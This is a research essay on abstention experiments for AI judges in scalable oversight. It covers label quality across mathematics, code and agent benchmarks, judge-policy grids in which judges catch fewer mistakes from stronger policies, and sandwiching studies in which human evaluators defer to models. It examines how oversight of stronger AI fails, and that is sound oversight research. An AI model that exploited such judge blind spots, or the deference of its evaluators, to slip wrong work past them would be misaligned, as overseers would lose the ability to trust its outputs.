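Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The check is as valid for a superhuman policy as for a weak one, but it shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists other translation mistakes, such as missing brackets, wrong quantifiers and omitted assumptions.

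Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found 398 machine-certified defects in 13 versions of five benchmarks. The versions contain about 10,000 problems but overlap heavily, so these figures do not give an error rate. After they corrected 20 unprovable statements, two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Other faults make problems easier. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes formal versions that leave out part of the original problem or add helpful assumptions. The source statements can also be faulty. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 18 of 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost necessary context before anyone translated them.

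It is unclear whether the judge should see formal or informal proofs. A Lean proof can fail because of one misnamed lemma, which reveals little about the mathematics, and an informal proof can be right even if nobody has translated it into Lean. One solution is to ask each policy whether a statement is true, show the judge the policy's informal argument, and take the label from a machine-checked proof or disproof of the statement, from any source.

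Programs are usually labeled by tests hidden from both the policy and the judge. Small sets of tests let wrong programs through. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests increased. Even official contest tests can miss errors. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that received full marks on a contest problem about 200,000 cows playing a game, but exceeded the time limit when every cow had the same strategy, because it had to run a loop 40 billion times.

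The tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of changes to real software, sometimes accept wrong changes and reject correct ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of the changes that passed the tests were wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that, of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. For example, some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

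OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to a review assisted by AI agents, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Contest problems with many tests are therefore a safer choice for an abstention experiment.

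A program can score an agent's use of tools by checking the result, such as whether a database contains the right flight booking. Like a software test, the program will miss damage it wasn't written to check for, such as the cancellation of another booking, and it may reject an unusual but valid solution. The judge should see the agent's actions but have no access to the database, because looking up the booking would make judging trivial.

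### Gaps and errors made on purpose

An experimenter can make a judge less able to assess answers by withholding information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), models read an article and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, and a tool checked those quotes against the article. Labels are easy to obtain because anyone with the article can verify them, and the experimenter can get plenty of wrong answers by assigning models to argue for them.

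However, the judge in this design lacks information rather than ability, and it can detect that the article is missing. It might abstain sensibly here and still not detect that it has failed to follow a proof. Withheld texts work best as a control, because a judge that remains confident when the evidence is plainly missing is unlikely to abstain when it has misunderstood a step.

Planting errors in correct answers guarantees a supply of wrong ones. PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also used, gets its wrong answers this way. The label is wrong only if the original answer was already faulty or the change doesn't introduce an error. However, the policy didn't make these mistakes itself, so planting the same kinds of error in every policy's answers cannot show whether stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to notice.

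BrokenArXiv, one of the benchmarks in *Beyond Benchmarks*, may offer a way around this. It alters statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. However capable the policy is, any proof it gives must contain a mistake of its own making. The experimenter can label an answer just by checking whether it is presented as a proof.

As policies improve, they produce fewer proofs of false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided claiming a proof for 4.5% of the false statements, GPT-5.4 for 37.7%, and GPT-5.5 for 71.7%. GPT-5.5's remaining false proofs also come from the statements it was most easily misled by, so a fair comparison would use statements that every policy claimed to prove. The experimenter also needs a separate source of correct proofs, because a proof of a true statement may still be wrong.

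### Experts and later events

Experts can label work that no program can score. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept changes written by AI. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

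Expert labelling is slow and expensive, and specialists may be unavailable. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of the 70 research-level problems in the CritPt benchmark. Expert labels also become unreliable when policies overtake the experts, which is when an abstention experiment most needs reliable labels. Experts should also mark answers without knowing which policy wrote them. In 2025, the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer mathematics competition marked an AI-written entry without knowing its origin.

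Forecasts need no expert to grade them, because each prediction can eventually be checked against what happens. The outcome is independent of every model and cannot have been in the training data. But if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a policy that rightly predicts it will still be wrong 30% of the time. Even an ideal judge could be no more than 70% sure that the prediction is right, so it might abstain because the event is uncertain and not because the policy is too strong to assess. Forecasts can also take months to resolve, and one election may decide dozens of questions at once.

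### When strong policies make too few mistakes

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on both AIME and HMMT, another high-school contest, and 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the previous year's Olympiad had scored just under 5% on it. The 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT together have 63 problems, so a model with 97% accuracy would get about two wrong if it tried each problem once. If 2% of the labels were wrong, about 40% of the answers marked wrong at this level of accuracy would be correct.

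Other subjects have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which found that leading models' scores had become hard to tell apart on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several models score above 90% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer include it.

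Harder questions help only for a while, because models improve quickly. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Fewer people can check hard questions, so their answer keys tend to contain more errors, and a benchmark may look difficult only because its problems are faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3% on CritPt, but it scored 87.5% on the 54 problems that remained after Ansari and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty ones. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, writing and verifying new tasks also takes too long to keep pace with the models.

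Audited hard questions can still supply a useful series. Ansari and colleagues kept 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and gave each model four attempts, for a total of 464 answers. The number of wrong answers follows from the scores:

| Policy | Score after the audit | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.8% | 284 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 163 |
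| Kimi K3 | 72.8% | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.7% | 113 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.7% | 99 |

Qwen and Gemini had no tools and the other models did, so an experimenter would have to collect the answers again under equal conditions. A judge might well miss the kind of mistakes that remain. In a similar benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed on all four attempts that a system was superconducting, because it overlooked a limiting case that the question allowed.

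Experimenters can also use a weaker judge with weaker policies. A model with 7 billion parameters could judge policies with up to 70 billion on problems that leading models solve easily. These weaker models often make mistakes, and experimenters can use stronger models to find errors in the answer keys. However, the results may not apply to stronger pairs with the same capability gap. Repeating the experiment with such a pair would test this.

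Formal proofs avoid the decline in label quality because the checker works however strong the policy is. They also left more room for improvement in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of the research-level statements in MathArena's Lean benchmark, though newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Weaker pairs are the most practical basis for a full series, and formal proofs or proofs of false statements can extend it to policies whose outputs people can no longer check.

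### Whether the results carry over to open-ended work

Abstention would be most useful on work that is hard to score, such as a research plan or the design of a large software system. Results from tasks with known answers may carry over to this work, partly because the judge never sees the answer key. It has to follow the argument in a contest solution and estimate whether it holds, just as it would with a research plan. If it abstains when it loses track of a long proof, it may do the same with a long plan.

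When a task has a short answer, the judge can solve it and compare results, as Zhou and colleagues' judges often did. A judge's doubt might be useful only when it comes from disagreement with the judge's own answer. Its abstention would then seem well founded in mathematics but fail on research plans, which have no single answer to compare.

Results from one kind of task may not hold for another. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared judges who read a debate between two stronger models with judges who answered alone. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the article the questions were about, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that judges rely on different information in different fields. Hiding the evaluated models' tool use made judges' estimates of capability about four times less accurate in cybersecurity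 but no less accurate in coding. Afrin and Shihab's corrections to judges' confidence often did harm when applied to a new kind of task.

Whether a software change counts as correct also depends on whether tests or maintainers judge it. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the software changes METR studied, even though those changes had passed their tests. An evaluator could therefore be well calibrated about whether a change passes its tests but badly overconfident about whether maintainers would accept it.

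That study also suggests a direct test of transfer. An experimenter could set a judge's abstention threshold using test results, then check whether the judge abstains on changes that passed the tests but that maintainers would reject. If the judge confidently accepts those changes, its abstention has not transferred even within the same code files. Until someone runs such experiments, a judge's success on checkable tasks remains weak evidence about open-ended work, and its exact threshold is least likely to transfer.

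The table ranks the domains by their usefulness for an abstention experiment, assuming that the experimenter audits the labels.

| Rank | Domain | Typical label error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics with final answers | Faulty keys, unrecognised equal answers, right answers from wrong reasoning | Main series, with weaker judges and policies |
| 2 | Contest programs with hidden tests | Too few tests | Second main series |
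| 3 | Planted errors and proofs of false statements | Harmless changes, faults in the original | More wrong answers from strong policies |
| 4 | Machine-checked proofs | Formal statement differs from the problem | Policies too strong for people to check |
| 5 | Expert-labelled work | Disagreement, limited expertise | Small test of transfer to open-ended work |
| 6 | Tool use scored by program | Unchecked side effects, rejected valid solutions | Judges of AI agents |
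| 7 | Multiple-choice science and law | Lucky guesses, faulty or outdated keys | Cheap pilot study |
| 8 | Texts withheld from the judge | Few, if people check the text | Control in which the judge should abstain |
| 9 | Forecasts | Good predictions that fail by chance | Slow check on new material |

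## Grids of judges and policies with known answers

An experimenter with a reliable answer key can run a grid experiment, in which every judge grades every policy's answers without seeing the key. The experimenter then uses the key to score the judges. The results form a table with one row per judge and one column per policy. Each column compares the judges on the same answers. If the columns run from the weakest policy to the strongest, each row shows how a fixed judge performs as the policies become more capable.

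The same models can serve as both judges and policies. In a grid of 15 models, 15 of the 225 cells contain a model marking its own answers, and 105 contain a weaker model marking a stronger one. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two policies of similar ability, so a drop from one column to the next may only reflect a quirk of one policy. A large grid can show whether the decline continues across many columns and recurs in most rows, which would be much harder to explain that way.

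### Error detection along a row

Zhou and colleagues built a grid of this size from GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Besides the eight mathematics benchmarks, they used 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 questions from three benchmarks of logic and graduate-level science. Each model answered all 4,444 questions 64 times, and every judge graded eight of its answers to each question. Four of the eight were right and four wrong where possible. If a model had produced fewer than four of either kind, they kept all of those and filled the remaining places with the other kind. The full grid contains about 8 million verdicts.

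They compared policies on the matched sets of questions described earlier. They drew one answer per question from each policy, so that every policy contributed the same number of answers, and averaged the results over eight random draws.

Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers from nearly every policy. In all three subject areas, nearly all judges detected a smaller share of wrong answers as the policies improved. For example, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

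Faulty labels could not explain a drop this large. If half of Qwen3-32B's apparent mistakes were actually right answers, and the judge rejected 5% of those, it would have to reject 29% of the real mistakes to reject 17% overall. That is still far below 68%. The judge and the stronger policy are both Qwen models, which may account for part of the drop, but judges from other families also caught fewer mistakes as the policies improved.

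Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with other judges and prompts, and error detection still fell with stronger policies every time. They tried a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and two other prompts for Qwen2.5-72B, including one with an instruction to solve the problem before marking the answer. They also tried Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes, in which the models reason at length before giving a verdict. These reasoning judges caught more mistakes on easier problems than on harder ones, which the ordinary judges did not do consistently.

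### Why the mistakes become harder to catch

Weaker policies often make mistakes that a judge can notice without solving the problem. One problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that the sum is odd if one person picks 2 and the other picks an odd prime, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the answer.

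Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such surface errors in 98,782 wrong answers. It checked whether each answer contradicted itself, got basic arithmetic or a basic mathematical fact wrong, or ended without a final answer. The share of wrong answers with surface errors fell as the policies' ability rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, partly because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook contradictions in better-written solutions.

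A more direct test would compare, separately for each policy, how often the judge detects wrong answers with and without surface errors. A change in the kinds of mistake could produce the whole decline, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a judge always catches 80% of mistakes with surface errors and 15% of the others. If the share with surface errors falls from 80% for the weakest policy to 5% for the strongest, the judge's overall detection rate falls from 67% to 18%.

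Judges also reject correct answers when they make mistakes themselves. In another example, two people each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and the second person then moves a random ball back. GPT-4o accepted that two of the six possible balls would make the bags match again, but rejected the correct probability of 1/3 and gave 1/5 instead. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, according to GPT-4.1-mini. A judge should sometimes abstain when its answer differs from the policy's, because its own may be wrong.

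A judge that relies on its own solution can do worse than chance. In the extreme case, it always gets a three-option question wrong, so it rejects every right answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because a policy that answers wrongly picks the same option as the judge about half the time. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for judges that scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions.

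A judge that can solve a problem may still miss other models' mistakes on it. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates of nearly 100%, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 10 points. Confidence based on how easily each judge solved a problem would not reflect this difference.

A stronger judge may not catch many more errors when the policy is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B in detecting errors narrowed as the policies improved. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest policy, both judges caught fewer than half of the mistakes, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. So if a weak judge abstains and passes a case to a stronger one, the stronger one may need to abstain too.

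### Unfamiliar answers and retraining

A judge may also do worse on a new policy's answers because they differ from the answers it was trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this by training judges on answers from either weak or strong policies. The weak policies solved 17% to 26% of the problems in DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 difficult mathematics problems, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%.

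Each judge saw two answers from the same policy, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one. It saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so a judge that guessed would score 25%. Singh and colleagues trained three models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught a model to imitate correct verdicts and their explanations from GPT-4o, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and the third method combined the two. They left each model's own answers out of its training data.

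Two of their measures describe how a judge copes with stronger policies:

- FutureProof = score on strong answers − score on weak answers, for a judge trained on weak answers
- RefreshAdvantage = score on strong answers after training on strong answers − score on strong answers after training on weak answers

These are the results on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data, with differences calculated before rounding:

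| Judge | Training | Weak answers | Strong answers | FutureProof | Strong answers, after training on strong answers | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | −4.2 | 42.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | −5.5 | 40.9% | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | 59.3% | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | −4.0 | 43.9% | +2.0 |
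| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | −1.6 | 59.2% | +4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | 60.9% | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | −0.9 | 47.7% | +1.1 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 | 69.7% | +4.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | 71.1% | +5.9 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. With about 2,500 pairs in each test set, a drop of less than 3 points could be due to chance. The judges also share test sets, so nine negative results are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

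Unfamiliarity with the strong policies explains only part of the drop, because the three models also lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points before any of this training. The strong policies' answers may be harder to judge, or the questions may be harder. Singh and colleagues could use a question only if the policy had given both right and wrong answers to it, and stronger policies tend to give both on harder questions.

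RefreshAdvantage is the cleaner measure because the test pairs stay the same and only the judge's training changes. Training on strong answers helped all nine judges, and eight of them then scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, so retraining could reverse much of the original drop. But a judge trained on newer answers is a different evaluator, so an abstention experiment has to treat it as a separate row of the grid. Comparing the two rows would show whether the original judge had abstained on answers only because they were unfamiliar.

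The same study gives a reason to keep test questions out of a judge's training data. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods on strong answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to questions it had seen in training and 71.1% on questions it had not.

### When agreement follows the policy's accuracy

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. In one task, a user describes a purchase and asks whether it looks unusual given their normal spending. A good plan checks the time of the purchase, checks the amount, and combines the two results. Five policies wrote plans for 3,808 tasks, and six judges marked the plans. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, with increasingly vague wording but the same reference plan.

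Judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four things: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same four things by comparing the plan with the reference. Agreement is 100% minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's, so if a judge gave 1 where the program gave 0.5, agreement on that score would be 50%.

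Every combination of judge and policy showed lower agreement on hard requests than on easy ones. Agreement fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges could not see the reference plan. Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without the reference, agreement converged to between 77% and 82% for all six judges, regardless of their size. They attribute this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task.

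The band describes averages better than individual results, which ranged from 69.0% to 84.6%. For any one policy, the six judges were within 5 points of one another, but their average differed by almost 14 points between policies. The policies' own accuracy explains much of this. A judge that gave full marks to every plan would have an agreement equal to the policy's average score, and the prompt without the reference told judges to give full marks by default. The table compares such a judge with the average of the six real ones, when they could not see the reference:

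| Policy | Full marks for every plan, easy | Real judges, easy | Full marks for every plan, hard | Real judges, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 83.5% | 86.5% | 65.5% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 90.9% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.7% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 95.2% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 86.0% | 72.9% | 79.5% |

The real judges never beat indiscriminate full marks by more than about 7 points, and on Llama-3.3-70B they did slightly worse.

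Each row shows the effect of difficulty, because the policy stays the same while the request becomes vaguer. The real judges' agreement fell by 6 to 16 points, while the policies' own scores fell by 9 to 18. Agreement may have fallen mainly because the policies made more mistakes and the judges let most of them through, so the drop doesn't show that the judges were worse at catching any given mistake on hard requests.

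The last column shows the effect of the policy because difficulty stays the same within it. Agreement rises from SmolLM3-3B to Llama-3.3-70B, apparently the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, but agreement, like raw accuracy, can rise simply because the policy is more accurate. General ability may also be a poor way to order the columns, since GPT-5.4's plans scored lower than those of three smaller models on hard requests.

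The judges' instructions also affected the comparison between policies. When Verma and colleagues changed the default from full marks to half marks, agreement on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than 1 point for the other three policies. The difference in agreement between SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.3-70B shrank from 13.7 points to 8.5. An abstention experiment could have the same problem if its prompt told the judge what to do when in doubt.

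Some of the labels are also questionable. In the example about the unusual purchase, Llama-3.3-70B checked the amount before the time. The order of those two steps makes no difference, but the program gave the plan only a third of the marks for order. Hard requests may have more faulty labels than easy ones. Three language models checked 198 of the tasks, and in 23% of them at least one model flagged that the hard version might not call for the same tools. The set of requests also differed between policies, because Verma and colleagues left out plans that the program could not read, which removed 15.6% of SmolLM3-3B's plans but only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's.

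### Adding abstention and confidence to the grids

None of the three studies let judges abstain or measured their confidence. The studies also used models much weaker than the best available in December 2026. A current judge would probably catch more of Qwen3-32B's mistakes than Qwen2.5-72B did, so figures such as 17% are weak evidence about today's judges. The relation between policy strength and error detection is more likely to hold for current judges, since it held for judges of very different sizes.

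Verma and colleagues released every verdict, so anyone could calculate, without new model runs, how often each judge deducted marks when the program did. Doing this separately for each policy would show whether error detection fell. Half marks are not a reliable measure of abstention, because a judge can confidently and correctly give half marks to a partly correct plan. When judges could see the reference, they gave half marks in 12% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) to 28% (GPT-5.4) of verdicts.

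Verma and colleagues argue that half marks reflect uncertainty, because the judges that often gave them gained most when the scores were converted to pass or fail. But the conversion turned every half mark into whichever verdict matched the program's, so those judges were bound to gain. A separate "cannot tell" option would avoid the ambiguity.

The paired answers that Singh and colleagues used offer a better substitute. If a judge changes its choice when the two answers swap places, an experimenter can count that as an abstention. The published scores treat such a change as a failure, just like choosing the wrong answer twice. Two judges could therefore both score 55% and behave very differently:

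| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 55% | 55% |
| Wrong both times | 5% | 40% |
| Changes its choice | 40% | 5% |
| Coverage | 60% | 95% |
| Selective risk | 8% | 42% |

These figures are invented. Separating the two kinds of failure in real results would show whether the judges that did worse on strong answers became less consistent or more often consistently wrong. The measure is imperfect because a judge that tends to pick whichever answer comes first may change its choice for that reason alone. The judge also has the information that one of the two answers is right, which it would not have when marking a single answer.

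The grid by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to a full abstention experiment, and one row of it, with a single judge and all 15 policies, would be enough for a start. If each policy supplied one right and one wrong answer to each of 500 questions, the judge would have 15,000 answers to mark. Marking them once with a forced verdict and once with the option to abstain would take 30,000 verdicts, less than 1% of the number in the original grid.

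An open-weight judge would also let the experimenter read the probability of each verdict. That probability may be close to 0 or 1 once the judge has written an explanation that favours one side, so it would be worth repeating the judgement several times on a sample of answers. The repeated runs would need some randomness, because the original judges always chose the most likely next word, which would produce much the same text each time.

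## Sandwiching studies with human evaluators and assisted judges

The judges in the grid experiments were models working alone. In a sandwiching study, the evaluators are usually people who get help, often from the model they are assessing. Besides judging an answer or abstaining, they can defer, which means accepting the answer because the model is probably right. Deference is easily mistaken for good judgement, so an abstention experiment has to measure it separately.

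### Who does what

In the full design that Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts prompt or train a model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. Experts only score the result. If they helped earlier, the study could not show whether non-experts can succeed without expert help, as they will have to once models surpass the experts.

Researchers often simplify this design. Bowman's participants could only chat with an already trained model, and an answer key replaced the experts. In their study of software requirements, Zhou and colleagues mostly used one language model to play the non-expert and another to score the results against a checklist. This is cheap, but a capable model playing a non-expert may know things a real non-expert does not, so its "DontKnow" replies are weak evidence about when people would abstain.

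Bowman and colleagues recruited two groups of five people. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and 100 others without it, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 25% to 100%. They learned the right answer after each question, which would not be possible if nobody could check the model's answers.

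Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so outperformed the model. The results for the other eight were:

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
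| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |

Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across the five confidence levels.

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but they became much more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, it rose from 38% to 75%, which improved calibration because people without help had been underconfident.

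High confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Abstaining on the other 16 questions would have reduced the error rate only from 22% to 19%. On QuALITY, abstaining on 11 questions would have reduced it from 14% to 12%. Combining votes multiplies the participants' probabilities, which pushes confidence towards the extremes, so individual ratings might have been a better guide.

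### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants thought it helped to cross-examine the model, for example by asking about each option separately and resetting the conversation in between. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, they found that participants on MMLU sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a replication with a stronger model.

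Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement on MMLU came from participants answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. They did not find this pattern on QuALITY, where participants had not read the whole story and would seldom have known the answer. The evidence is indirect. People may talk to the model for longer when a question is hard, in which case long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if cross-examination helped.

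An invented example shows how well the strategy can work without any checking. Without help, a person answering 100 four-option questions knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. They use the strategy first with a weaker model and then with a stronger one.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on the 40 questions the person knows | 20 | 40 |
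| Model right on the other 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Model's total | 50 | 90 |
| Person and model together | 70 | 90 |
| Model's mistakes that the person corrects | 20 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

With the weaker model, the pair scores 70, well above what either would score alone, so oversight looks successful. With the stronger model, the person contributes nothing, even though the pair's score rises to 90 and oversight looks even better. The remaining mistakes are all on questions the person cannot answer, and the person accepts every one.

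### Confidence that rises on wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who chatted with it were right on 69%, significantly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. Others, who first read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each option, were right on 73%, not significantly different from the model.

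In the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), the probability participants gave to the model's answer typically rose from about 53% to 81%. It rose less when the model was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes. Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong beforehand, and 72 of the 192 answered that question correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies.

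Participants who read the debates were right more often when the model was wrong, but their probabilities were less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for participants who saw no debate. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to deference. The second group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. In an abstention experiment, an evaluator who accepted everything with high confidence could likewise appear better calibrated as the policies improved.

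The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and set the slider again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots, and set the slider a final time. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4.

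GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%. Ten other people who did their own research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Over the whole procedure they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research was of some use. But many seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

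Research also raised the average probability that participants gave to the correct option. This alone does not show that they were checking the answers, because GPT-4 was usually right and the average would have risen even if their confidence in all its answers had increased equally.

Both experiments used a single level of policy accuracy and old models, so they cannot show how people's confidence changes as policies improve. Participants also could not abstain, although they could leave the slider at 50%, which counted as half a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues released their data, so it may be possible to compare how often sliders finished near 50% when GPT-4 was right and when it was wrong.

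### Recording deference separately from abstention

A person who cannot assess an answer may abstain, which sends it to someone else for review, or defer, which lets it pass unchecked. Because deferring is recorded as an ordinary acceptance, perhaps a confident one, an experiment that records only verdicts and abstentions would count a deferring evaluator as one who can still judge the policy.

The experimenter can separate trust from persuasion by asking for a probability before the evaluator sees the policy's answer, after they see the bare answer, and after they read its working. Suppose an evaluator gives option A a probability of 50%, raises it to 75% on learning that the policy chose A, and raises it to 80% after reading the working. Most of the increase came before the evaluator had seen any argument, so it probably reflects trust in the policy, although a bare answer sometimes reminds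 a person of something they know, which would have the same effect. Recchia's participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning together, so their slider responses can't be used to separate trust from persuasion.

The evaluator also needs a reason to abstain. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but they were asked to try not to, and the analysis counted that reply as wrong. The study therefore supports few conclusions about abstention.

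Paying evaluators to abstain gives them a reason to do so when they are unsure. Suppose a correct verdict earns £1, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns 70p. Someone who wants to maximise their expected earnings should abstain whenever they are less than 70% confident. Cautious people will abstain more often, but this matters less if the same people judge every policy for the same payments.

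However, if participants know that the policy is right 75% of the time, they can accept every answer without reading it and earn an average of 75p per question, more than they would earn by passing. They would earn even more this way with a better policy. Abstention would then fall along the series even if participants could assess fewer of the answers. One solution is to use equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each policy and to tell participants so. Accepting everything then earns an average of only 50p per question, and a person who cannot assess an answer earns more by passing.

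That arrangement removes much of the temptation to defer that people would face in real use. A second group could judge the policies' natural output and learn each policy's true accuracy. If the second group abstains less on the same wrong answers, the difference shows how much a policy's good record reduces how often people abstain.

For each policy, the experimenter can then report how often participants passed, rejected the answer, accepted an answer they already favoured, or switched to the policy's answer. Switches to wrong answers are the most important, because the policy led participants to abandon a correct belief or to adopt a wrong answer when they had none. With more than two options, participants can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

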